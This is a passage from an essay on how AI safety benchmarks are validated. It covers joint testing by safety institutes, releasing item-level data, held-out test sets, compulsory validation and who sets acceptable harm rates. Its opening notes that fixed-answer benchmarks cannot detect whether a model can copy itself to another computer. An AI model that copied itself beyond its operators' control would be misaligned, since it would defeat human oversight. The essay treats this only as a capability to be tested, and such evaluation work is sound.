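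The choice of benchmarks made this result likely. All six, including MMLU and BBQ, are sets of questions with fixed answers, and Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks. Such questions can hardly show whether a model can copy itself to another computer, which has to be tested by having the model act as an agent. The study supports its conclusion that these benchmarks are not sufficient for the code, but it doesn't measure how well developers' full test suites cover it.

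### Three joint tests

Members of the international network have also tested models together. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran a model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The members documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents on problems that included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

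The network's three joint testing exercises are the closest thing AI has to chemistry's trials in several laboratories. A chemical trial checks whether one particular test works, whereas UK AISI says all three exercises aimed to refine best practices for testing. The pilot's published findings concern its methods and procedures rather than the model's results. To validate a safety benchmark as chemists validate a test, the network would need models with known faults and a limit, agreed in advance, on how much results could disagree. Its members have already done some of the hardest preparation by learning to run the same test in different countries.

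### The dispute over compulsory validation

The first argument for compulsory validation is that those who make a safety claim are not the ones most harmed if it is wrong. A company that advertises a chatbot as "94% safe" gains customers from the claim, but if it is wrong, most of the harm falls on patients, who cannot check it. Voluntary validation has not solved this problem. Only about half of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

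*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should also publish models' answers to individual questions, because total scores can hide serious faults. One example is a set of puzzles meant to test basic deduction, such as working out which animal Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the questions in each group mostly had the same answer. All 240 questions in one group had the answer "sheep", and 326 of the 329 in another had "wolf". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, which nobody could have discovered from the totals.

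Publishing answers can also leak the test to developers, so two recent American projects keep their test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data. NIST's AI centre also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell says that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that people can trust the results only if the data are held out.

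Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a secret test, and the audit of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of its problems. The paper on item-level data suggests compromises, such as giving verified auditors access or publishing the test after a fixed delay. Delayed publication suits a benchmark that developers are about to abandon, but one still in use needs auditors. Some questions should stay secret permanently. Canada's institute, quoted by UK AISI, favours maximum transparency but would withhold material such as datasets on chemical weapons.

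Cost is a more serious problem for small organisations than for large ones. For the invented dossier, three physicians each read 800 answers. At three minutes per answer, that is 120 hours of work, which a leading AI company could easily afford but a university group might not. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarking already concentrates prestige and influence in well-funded laboratories, and an expensive requirement could make this worse. Publishing item-level data is cheaper, because the evaluator already has the models' answers and mainly has to check and convert them.

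Validation can also be out of date by the time it is reported. If chatbot A's developer releases a new version the week after the physicians finish, the dossier's error rates for A no longer apply. Approval procedures as slow as those used for chemicals are therefore unworkable, but a duty to publish evidence is still feasible, since physicians can label 400 answers from the new version within days. The OECD's 2004 principles, which set no pass mark, are a useful precedent.

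These objections favour a narrow requirement over none. It could apply to companies that use a score to tell the public or a regulator that their product is safe, but not to researchers comparing two prototypes. Those companies would have to publish a dossier and give auditors access to the questions.

### Who should set the acceptable error

A dossier can show that chatbot A's harm rate is probably between 1.1% and 3.9%, but not whether 2% is the right limit. In chemistry, the OECD leaves the final decision on fitness for purpose to the authority responsible for the regulation.

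Any limit implies a judgement about how harms compare with benefits. Suppose an unsafe answer does k times as much harm as a safe answer does good, compared with whatever the patient would have done without the chatbot. Harm and benefit are equal when the harm rate is

1 / (1 + k)

A limit of 2% therefore implies that k is 49. The evidence is not enough to decide at that limit, but it would be enough if k were 20 or 100. If k is 20, the limit is 4.8%, A's whole interval is below it, and the company can release the chatbot. If k is 100, the limit is 1.0%, the whole interval is above it, and the company should not release the chatbot.

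Physicians can estimate how much damage unsafe answers do, but that doesn't make them the right people to decide how much damage patients should accept in exchange for quick advice. The developer is a worse choice because it profits from a higher limit on acceptable damage. Commercial interests can also affect the test itself. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, that the partnership stayed secret until OpenAI released o3, and that the agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

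For a product that anyone can use, a public health authority that has consulted patients has the best claim to set the limit. A hospital could set a stricter one for its own patients. Whoever sets a limit should do so before the physicians read any answers, as researchers who preregister a study commit to their methods before they collect data. If the company chose the limit after seeing the results for A, it could choose 4% and pass.
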